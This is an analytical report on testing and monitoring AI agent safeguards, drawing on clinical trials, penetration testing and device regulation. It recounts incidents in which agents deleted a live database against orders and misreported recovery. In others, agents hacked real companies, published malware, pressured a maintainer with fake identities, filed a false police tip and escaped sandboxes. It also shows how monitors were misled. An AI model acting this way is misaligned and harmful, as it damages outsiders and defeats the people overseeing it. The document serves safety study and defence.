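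People and software seem to miss the same things. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode failed to stop 116 of the planted commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those 116. Adding a typical tester as a second reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that uses employees' complaints to measure what the check misses may therefore find very little, because its employees are likely to miss the same things.

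Developers supplement real traffic with synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure safety. Their reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or to steal or upload data, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block and that its researchers often agreed, though a database owner might not. In a similar test by Anthropic, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

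Invented cases can be too easy or too hard. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions, far more than the 17% Anthropic reported. The testers had deliberately made the permissions ambiguous, and some of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without checking. Neither result can be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real users give ambiguous instructions.

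The denominator also matters when comparing two safeguards. Anthropic's figures for serious harm in ordinary use, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode, are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which may run longer and do more, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differ that much, but the published figures don't rule it out.

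A company can avoid part of the problem by monitoring the database instead of the check. Each night, a program could compare the customer table with the previous day's backup and list every record that had disappeared or changed without a matching request. This would reveal a deletion regardless of how the command reached the database or whether anyone had found it suspicious. It wouldn't reveal copying, so the company could also add a few fictitious customers with working email addresses to the table. A message to one of them would mean that someone had taken the list, although a thief who never used it would go undetected.

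### Studies that companies promise and don't finish

Monitoring also depends on someone continuing to do it after the product is on sale, and the drug industry's record on this was poor for years. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) looked at the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. They found that five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments (31%) and submitted only another 8 for the agency's review.

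The unfinished studies mattered because the trials before approval had been small. Eight of the drugs had gone through a faster review, and companies had typically tested their efficacy on only 104 patients taking the drug. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 104 had could still affect almost 3% of users. Moore and Furberg found that by 2013, 5 of the 20 drugs had received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

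Until 2007, the FDA could only ask a company to agree in writing to do a study, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. Congress then allowed it to require studies and to fine companies that didn't do them. The results seem to have improved since. In a review of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials, or 86%, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later review counted only trials, while the 85 commitments included other kinds of study. Companies published 75% of the safety trials they had completed, compared with 94% of the efficacy trials.

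In fiscal year 2024, 30% of the open studies that the FDA had required were not on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*.

An agent developer that releases a safeguard early and promises to study it later has the same incentive to put off the study. The delay would do more damage than it does with drugs, because the developer would have replaced the agent's model many times within five years. A company that buys the safeguard could make the promise harder to forget by setting an end date for the agent's permission to delete records. If nobody has reviewed the commands the safeguard allowed that month by the end date, the permission lapses, and employees delete records by hand until the review is done.

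## Incidents involving AI agents as evidence

Monitoring mostly produces counts, but it occasionally uncovers a serious failure that investigators can reconstruct command by command. Security engineers and doctors both learn from detailed accounts of individual failures, and several involving AI agents became public in 2025 and 2026.

### What a single case can establish

An incident shows that a failure is possible and how it happened. The PocketOS deletion, for example, revealed a way around Railway's 48-hour delay. But incidents alone can't show how often a failure happens or whether a safeguard makes it rarer, because both require a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

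Even a company with complete records may not know which runs to count when calculating an incident rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or one in 23,500. After finding a seventh run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. But when it recreated similar conditions in a simulation, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The first two rates are probably low because few of those runs gave a model both a hacking task and an open internet connection. In the simulation, the model always had a hacking task that it could finish only by going beyond its permitted targets.

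Which incidents are known also depends on who was looking. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean more companies are checking their records.

### Four cases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, it deleted the live database anyway and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. The deletion was an accident. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but no technical control enforced that instruction, so the agent had no safeguard to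 bypass.

Anthropic's seven runs came from four incidents in 2026, all in exercises where a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

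The organisations would reasonably say they were attacked, but nobody had manipulated the agents. The Opus 4.7 incident was mostly an accident of mistaken identity, although the model had identified the company as real and never checked whether it had permission. The Mythos 5 incident is closer to a workaround, because the model kept looking for another route whenever it was blocked.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. This attempt was also a workaround, since the agent was trying to finish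 its exercise.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that Mythos 5 made, a rate of 21%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. But one agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be.

In the last case, which was not a hacking exercise, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model submitted a Philadelphia police form falsely saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting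 forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This was an accident, because the agent misjudged what it was free to do and had no restriction to bypass.

### Running a case again

A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a rash can restart the drug to see whether the rash returns, though this may be dangerous. Researchers can restart an AI agent from a recorded point hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, which partly makes up for the lack of a control group in a single case.

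Such reruns changed Anthropic's view of its incidents. In July, it was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models it had investigated by then was the one that stopped, though it warned against drawing conclusions from isolated cases. In September, it reported that this model had continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic had also described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

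For Mythos 5, the researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model stated that it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. Telling it plainly that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead.

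Another experiment tested a possible safeguard by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic had suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The experiment makes that less certain, because the reminder was less effective after only three turns and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. However, a limit stated at the start might hold better, since the model was already well into its plan when it received the reminder.

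Investigators can also replay an incident with a safeguard in place, much as Waymo replayed fatal crashes with its software driving. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check for coding agents, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. These figures don't show how much harm auto mode would have prevented, because Mythos 5 often tried another route after a block, and Anthropic didn't run enough tests to find out how often those attempts would succeed.

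A separate monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

The edited transcripts used in the reruns can't perfectly reproduce the original surroundings. Full simulations have the further problem that a model is right when it says the targets are fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people, and they saw similar results in other companies'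 models. This is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because the agent called it a game, but the failure rate in simulations still can't be taken as the rate in real use.

### Which test would have found the failure first

The answers in this table are judgements, and hindsight makes them look easier than they were.

| Incident | Type | Test most likely to have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
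| Replit deletion | Accident | Order the agent to delete a dummy table during a freeze and see whether anything stops it |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Mostly accident | Try to reach the internet from the test system before the exercise |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious software | Workaround | Give the model many tasks with no permitted solution, in a sealed copy |
| UK AISI incident | Workaround | The same, after checking which tasks have a permitted solution |
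| False police tip | Accident | Run a large sample of ordinary tasks on copied web pages |

With a simple boundary check, a tester could have found the open connection in minutes, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. But this check would have revealed only a fault in the test system. The models might behave the same way in a customer's network, where an internet connection is normal.

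The models' behaviour was harder to anticipate. Anthropic's audits before release didn't warn of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. The failure of those audits is probably more informative than the success of any test designed afterwards.

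A trial designer's approach seems best for the police tip, because nobody would have thought to list a murder tip form as a danger. A large enough random sample of pages would have included something like it. Anthropic was sampling pages this way, but on live websites.

### Why workarounds fit neither tradition

Penetration testers imagine an attacker who wants to cause harm. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, so a threat model listing outsiders and dishonest employees would not have covered it. It was also as persistent as a determined attacker, unlike the ordinary errors that a clinical trial counts.

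Everyday tasks rarely lead to workarounds, but Anthropic has tried to provoke them in simulations. One set gave the model a hacking exercise it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Another gave it ordinary coding and data tasks it couldn't finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox. The table gives results for six of the eight models tested.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
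|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. In another simulation, based on the incident OpenAI had disclosed, none of the eight models carried out the attack. A company that asks for an agent's workaround rate therefore has to say which obstacle the agent faces. Anthropic also warns that its testing program is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are likely to be higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce.

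For the customer database, the rate of harmful workarounds is the share of tasks in which something blocks the agent, multiplied by the chance that the agent then gets around the block harmfully. Suppose the check holds a command in 2% of tasks and the agent harmfully gets around 0.5% of those holds, which makes one harmful workaround in 10,000 tasks. A tester who deliberately blocks the agent in 1,000 tasks should see about five, as many as 50,000 ordinary tasks would produce. The company can get the 2% from its own logs, but it has no such record of how many attackers will turn up.

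This also makes false blocks more serious. Each one gives the agent a reason to look for another route, and because the task is legitimate, the agent may reasonably think its user wants it done. A company that makes its check stricter could reduce accidents but cause more workarounds. A comparison of total losses would include both effects, but a test that only sends dangerous commands to the check would miss the workarounds.

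### When the test does the harm

Most of these failures happened during tests. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why testing an agent is riskier than testing ordinary software. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails a test may change its strategy to get a better result, by planning again, finding another tool or looking for a route that nobody intended. Testers may also switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do without them, as Anthropic and UK AISI both did.

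Penetration testers and medical researchers can also cause harm, and both professions have developed protections. In a medical trial, for example, participants must give informed consent, and a review board independent of the researchers examines the plan before anyone enrols.

| Protection | Penetration test | Medical trial | Anthropic's misconfigured tests | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
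| Limits on the test | Written scope | Written protocol | No limit on where to search | No explicit limits on internet use |
| Permission | From the system's owner | From each participant | None from the organisations entered | None from the people targeted |
| A way to stop it | A contact on each side | A monitoring committee | No live monitoring | General security alerts |

The lack of permission is the most serious gap, because a better form would not have closed it. The software maintainer and the police were never meant to be part of a test, so nobody could have asked them for consent. Medicine has a similar problem with the oral polio vaccine, whose weakened virus can spread to people who never agreed to take it. When testers can't get consent from outsiders, they have to keep the test from affecting them.

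A written scope is also weaker protection with an agent than with a person. A human tester who goes outside it risks their career or prosecution, whereas an agent may lose track of the limit within a few turns, as Mythos 5 did in the reruns. Network controls have to enforce the scope as well. Lu recommends a second boundary around the sandbox, with separate controls that stay on even when testers relax those inside. A simulated outside system can sit between the two boundaries, so testers can see what an escaping agent does without exposing anyone to it.

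A review board might have led UK AISI to reconsider internet access sooner. The institute had deliberately allowed it, judging the risk acceptable with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Review boards often re-examine trials that are already under way. For agents, a new model would be a better trigger for another review than a fixed date.

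Stopping rules need the most adaptation. The committee monitoring a clinical trial may meet only every few months, but UK AISI's agents did all their damage between 25 and 28 July. The institute ended every run within an hour of a security alert. That is fast by medical standards, but it was three days after the first unsanctioned action. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that automatically halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which makes them safer, but models may recognise them as tests more easily.

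Stopping the agent may not stop the work it has started. Lu notes that it may have scheduled a later task or handed work to another agent, so testers need a record of everything it starts. UK AISI's agents, for example, left accounts online that later agents reused. Testers also have to tell the people affected. The sponsor of a US drug trial generally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction after establishing that the drug may have caused it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A similar deadline would have helped only if someone had been checking what Claude submitted.

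## Approaches that combine trials with security testing

Regulators of medical devices and cars have already had to combine evidence about accidents with evidence about attacks. An insulin pump can deliver the wrong dose because of a software fault or because someone has broken into it over a wireless connection, so its maker needs evidence about both. Makers of cars with software-controlled brakes need the same two kinds of evidence.

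### Two risk assessments for one device

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices usually have to run clinical trials before selling them, while most others only have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. Since March 2023, makers of new devices with software that can connect to the internet have also had to send the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, recommends what else to include.

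The FDA wants a safety assessment and a separate security assessment, because the possible harms and the ways of rating them differ. Device makers should also check that a measure against one kind of risk doesn't create another. For example, a pump that locks after three wrong passwords keeps out intruders but could also keep out a nurse in an emergency. Similarly, stricter blocking by the database check can provoke workarounds.

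The threat model should cover everything the device connects to, including the hospital's network and the servers that send updates. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or repeat messages on it. The equivalent for an agent would be to assume that an attacker can write anything the agent reads. Makers should also consider attacks that harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor in a hospital when there are too few staff to watch the patients in person.

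In the safety assessment, a device maker can estimate how often a part will fail from how often it has failed before. The FDA says the likelihood of a security incident can't be calculated from historical data or modelling, so makers should instead rate exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a flaw. Before release, they can either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating that will hold for the device's whole life. If a penetration tester managed to exploit a flaw, the FDA expects that flaw to become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages.

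A fault's past frequency is a poor guide to its danger when an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Suppose a patient monitor restarts when a nurse presses two buttons together, which happens by accident once a year. A safety engineer might reasonably leave the fault alone, but an attacker who learned of it could trigger it all day. Likewise, a complaint form that makes an agent copy the customer table would deserve a high risk rating even if no customer had ever sent one.

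The FDA's claim is too strong for large groups, since insurers do estimate how many of their clients will suffer a break-in. It is more convincing for a new flaw in a new device, which has no history. The agency also uses history itself, since it wants makers to design out any flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, but a flaw's absence from the list doesn't make it safe.

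The FDA asks medical device makers who ran their penetration tests, how independent the testers were of the developers, what they tested, for how long and by what methods. It also asks for the original report from any outside tester and an explanation for each finding the maker has decided not to fix. A company buying an agent safeguard could ask the developer for the same documents.

Testing should continue after release, for example once a year, because security controls "may degrade as new risks, threats, and attack methods emerge". Makers must also supply patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. To avoid delaying patches, the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) treats most of them as improvements that don't require advance notice to the agency. The exceptions are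 a small share of patches for flaws that may endanger patients.

The guidance's rule on updates would fit agents badly. The FDA asks for less paperwork when a change is unlikely to affect security, and one of its examples is a new algorithm that doesn't alter the device's structure or connections. Replacing the AI model inside the database check could match that example, but it might affect which attacks succeed more than any other update would, so an agent regulator would have to treat a new model as a major change.

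### Separate standards for cars

Carmakers use one standard for faults and another for attacks. Under ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether the driver could still avoid that harm. For the worst combinations of ratings, such as for steering that turns by itself at high speed, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

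ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks on cars. Engineers rate how feasible each attack is from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. They rate accidental faults partly by how often the car is in conditions that make the fault dangerous, so a fault that is dangerous only on ice gets a lower rating for a car that seldom drives on ice. The difference matters because an attacker can wait until the car is on ice.

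Neither standard covers a car that works as designed but mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Carmakers have a third standard, ISO 21448, for such cases. Many agent accidents are similar. When an agent confuses the live customer table with the test copy, no component has failed, so a company that looked only for faults and attackers would miss the problem.

In countries that apply the UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity, a carmaker must have a cybersecurity management system to get a new type of car approved. Safety requirements apply separately, so a carmaker can't use a good crash record to make up for lacking this system, or good security to make up for bad brakes.

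### Strict testing or fast learning

Microsoft found a similar division when it compared eight fields. Civil aviation, nuclear energy, medical devices and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing deal with systems that depend heavily on a changing environment. Testers in these two fields may mainly be trying to learn about risks, and a bad result doesn't necessarily lead to enforcement.

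The other two fields, genome editing and nanoscience, may be closer to AI because their risks vary so much with the application. Experts in those fields found it hard to set risk limits in the abstract. That difficulty supports testing an agent together with its credentials, backups and task.

Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from flexible rules, so its preference for them deserves some caution. Its grouping is also imprecise, because it puts medical devices in the strict group even though their makers can patch most security flaws without waiting for approval. A regulator can be strict about whether a pump delivers the right dose while still allowing quick software fixes. Microsoft's experts warned that early choices about testing are hard to undo, which is a reason to combine strict testing with quick fixes from the start.

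### Trial phases for security tools

In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) proposed testing AI security tools in four phases like those of a drug trial. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were testing such tools for the US Navy. The tools detect malware and intruders and, like agent safeguards, must stop harmful actions without blocking too many harmless ones.

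1. Experts examine the design and run small tests to see whether the idea could work. After meeting a few dozen companies, the researchers found that salesmanship made the merits hard to judge.
2. Testers compare tools in a laboratory on harmful and harmless files. One such contest used 100,000 files, and another ran hundreds of attack campaigns against a network with simulated users.
3. Testers try the tool in realistic conditions. Beside the protected computers they place decoys, which look almost the same but have no defences and play the part of the placebo. Hired attackers can speed up the results.
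4. The tool goes into ordinary use under continuous monitoring, and the developer can recall it if it proves ineffective or easy to attack.

The researchers had completed work resembling the first two phases but had not run their planned pilot with decoys, so the most original part of the scheme was untested. They also acknowledged that no such process can rule out an attack nobody has thought of.

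Unlike a placebo group, decoys can attract attackers who have given up on protected computers. A trial between companies would have the same problem. Suppose 20 attackers choose targets at random, with 10 starting on protected machines and 10 on decoys, and the tool stops half of the attacks it faces. Five attackers break into protected machines. The five who were stopped move to decoys, which raises the number of break-ins there from 10 to 15. The tool then appears to prevent two-thirds of break-ins, although it stops only half of the attacks it faces.

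Decoys would still solve an ethical problem in testing agents, because nobody would lose real records. A company could have one agent work on a table of fictitious customers without the check, and another do the same work on a second fictitious table with it. The results would be most useful for studying accidents, provided the tables were realistic enough that the agents didn't recognise them as fake.

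Recalls may be harder for software than for drugs because, as Begoli and colleagues note, customers may be bound by a contract or reluctant to drop a tool they have paid for. A company can make a recall easier by keeping the older approval step ready, so that withdrawing the automatic check doesn't stop all work on the database.

### A safety case built on attack tests

Each trial phase produces a result, but nothing specifies how good that result must be. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to calculate the required result. Their example is an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer must argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

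The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get answers to these requests, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after a given number of hours. For convenience, the developer tests some safeguards separately. For example, nobody loses an account during the main test, so the developer adds the time it would have taken to replace lost accounts, which another team has estimated.

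Next, the developer converts hours into risk. Let a be the number of people who attempt the harm in a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of how long they keep trying and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

A safeguard lowers p(t) because evading it leaves less time for the harmful project. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

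As an invented example, suppose ten people a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without the assistant, 2% succeed, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. With an unprotected assistant, 8% succeed after 20 weeks and 3% after ten. If evading the safeguards takes ten of the 20 weeks, 3% succeed and the expected damage is $300 million, which is $100 million more than without the assistant. A developer with a threshold of $150 million in added damage could release it.

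Testing continues after release, because many more people will be looking for weaknesses. The red team can search the internet for new techniques and buy them on black markets. If someone publishes a trick that cuts the evasion time to four weeks, and 6% of people succeed with the remaining 16 weeks, the added risk will eventually rise to $400 million. The developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses the threshold.

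Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, although they call that number arbitrary. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because people needed time to use it.

A month would not help protect the customer database, which an agent can delete in seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such fast harms. For deletions, a company can gain time to respond by making every deletion reversible for 48 hours, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident, and checking the database each night. Copying can't be reversed, so the company would have to limit in advance how many records the agent can read.

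The calculation is also only as reliable as its inputs, and Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In the invented example, 15 attempts a year instead of ten would bring the added risk to exactly $150 million. If the experts can't tell whether to expect ten attempts or 15, the developer can't use the calculation to decide whether to release the assistant. Choosing the most pessimistic number for every input wouldn't solve this, because the developer might then restrict a safe product. Clymer and colleagues worry about such false alarms.

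It is probably better to work backwards and calculate how many attackers it would take to cross the threshold. If the answer is 15, the company has little margin, but if it is 15,000, even a very poor estimate of the number of attackers is good enough. The model also shows which uncertainty matters most, which can help the company decide whether to pay for more attack tests or for better information about attackers.

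The example also assumes that a model's behaviour in tests is representative, partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That assumption is weaker now because newer models are better at recognising tests. The argument was also about an assistant answering a novice's questions, whereas an agent can do damage itself, so a safety case for an agent would need separate evidence that its behaviour in tests is representative.

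### Certificates and their expiry dates

A small company is unlikely to write a safety case, but it could look for a certificate. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines an audit of a developer's procedures with quarterly attack tests. The standard's creator also offers insurance, so it has a reason to certify as many agents as it can, but it could lose money if an agent it insures causes damage.

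Repeated tests are better than a certificate that lasts for years, but three months is still a long time between tests of an agent. If an agent gets a new model every ten weeks, about the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and is tested every 13 weeks, it will run on an untested model about 62% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its models will be replaced before they are ever tested. A certificate should therefore specify the model version and lapse when the developer replaces it, unless the new version has passed at least a shorter test. It should also specify the agent's permissions.

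### Outside assessors inside the companies

An outside tester sees only what the developer provides. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is therefore not enough. Harm may occur earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and much depends on procedures that outsiders can't observe, such as whether monitoring covers every use. A person with access to the developer's records could check these procedures, much as a trial inspector compares a published result with the patients' files.

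In October 2026, Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares their access to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

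METR published two assessments in November that show how this can work. They examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so they are evidence about the arrangement and not about agent safeguards. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden evidence.

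METR could also disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's view.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organization secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Transluce has six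 weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

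Another objection concerns conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

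METR's public disagreement with Anthropic, which came after Gyges wrote, is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions. The point about authority is harder to answer. Drug companies pay for their own trials and have an interest in the result, but the FDA can see the confidential data and refuse approval, whereas METR can only publish what the agreement allows or withdraw.

Before testing a safeguard, a developer and an assessor could agree on facts that nobody may remove from the published report. A working attack should stay secret until the developer has fixed the flaw, but publishing the number of attacks tried, the number that succeeded, the model version and the length of the test would give an attacker little help. A second team could then repeat the test, which would reduce the damage if the first team had been too friendly to the developer. Irene Solaiman of the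 AI company Hugging Face told TechCrunch, as EconoTimes reports, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### A combined plan for the customer database

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer sells the database check to 800 companies, whose agents each carry out 50 tasks a day. The companies currently approve destructive commands by hand. Before the plan begins, they all set up a 48-hour delay on permanent deletions and a backup that the agent can't reach.

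The developer starts with attack tests on a sealed copy of the system. Testers confirm that the delay applies to every known route to the database. Two experts who know the check's design then spend ten days each trying to delete or copy the customer table, with help from a program that adapts its attacks. Each also gets a version with a known hole, because if neither finds it, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the system is secure. If either expert copies the table, the developer limits how many records the agent can read per task and repeats the test.

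To look for workarounds, the developer gives the agent 1,000 ordinary tasks and blocks it partway through each. If the agent never works around a block in a harmful way, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the share of blocks that lead to a harmful workaround. If the check blocks 2% of tasks in ordinary use, that bound equals 0.6 harmful workarounds per 10,000 tasks.

The rollout then measures accidents and false blocks. For the first week, only 20 randomly chosen companies use the check, in case it has an obvious fault. If it works, the developer adds another 380 at random, so that half the companies use the check for a month while the other half keep approving commands by hand. Reviewers who don't know which group a company is in count the tasks after which it has to restore records. They also read a random sample of blocked commands to see how many were legitimate.

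Suppose manual approval leads to two restorations per 10,000 tasks and the developer hopes to halve that. The formula for comparing two rates gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0002 + 0.0001) / 0.0001² ≈ 236,000

tasks in each group, if all tasks are independent. With a correlation of 0.001 between tasks at the same company, 400 companies would need about 1,430 tasks each, which takes 29 days. With only 200 companies per group, no number of tasks would be enough, because the differences between companies would hide the effect.

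After the month, all the companies can have the check, and monitoring begins. A nightly program compares each table with its backup, and each table contains a few fictitious customers. With 40,000 tasks a day and one restoration per 10,000 tasks, the developer should expect 28 restorations a week. It could order a retest whenever there are 42 or more in a week. If restorations were independent, chance alone would trigger a retest about once every two and a half years, and a doubling of the rate would trigger one within a week 98% of the time. Some companies will cause several restorations at once, so false alarms would be more common than this.

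Attacks need a different trigger because even one success is serious. After a single message to a fictitious customer, the affected company would suspend its agent's access and call the testers back.

| Stage | Evidence | What stops or reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Attack tests and 1,000 blocked tasks | A permanent deletion, a copied table or a harmful workaround |
| First week, 20 companies | Errors and complaints | The check prevents ordinary work |
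| First month, 400 of 800 companies | Restorations and false blocks in a random comparison | More restorations than with manual approval |
| Ordinary use, all companies | Nightly comparisons and fictitious customers | 42 restorations in a week or one sign of copying |
| New model or new attack method | A shorter set of attack tests | Any attack that the earlier version resisted |

When a trigger goes off, the companies return to manual approval or have employees delete records themselves. The developer should agree on this with the companies beforehand, because following a rule that stops 800 agents is harder than writing one.

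### Paying for it, and doing it again

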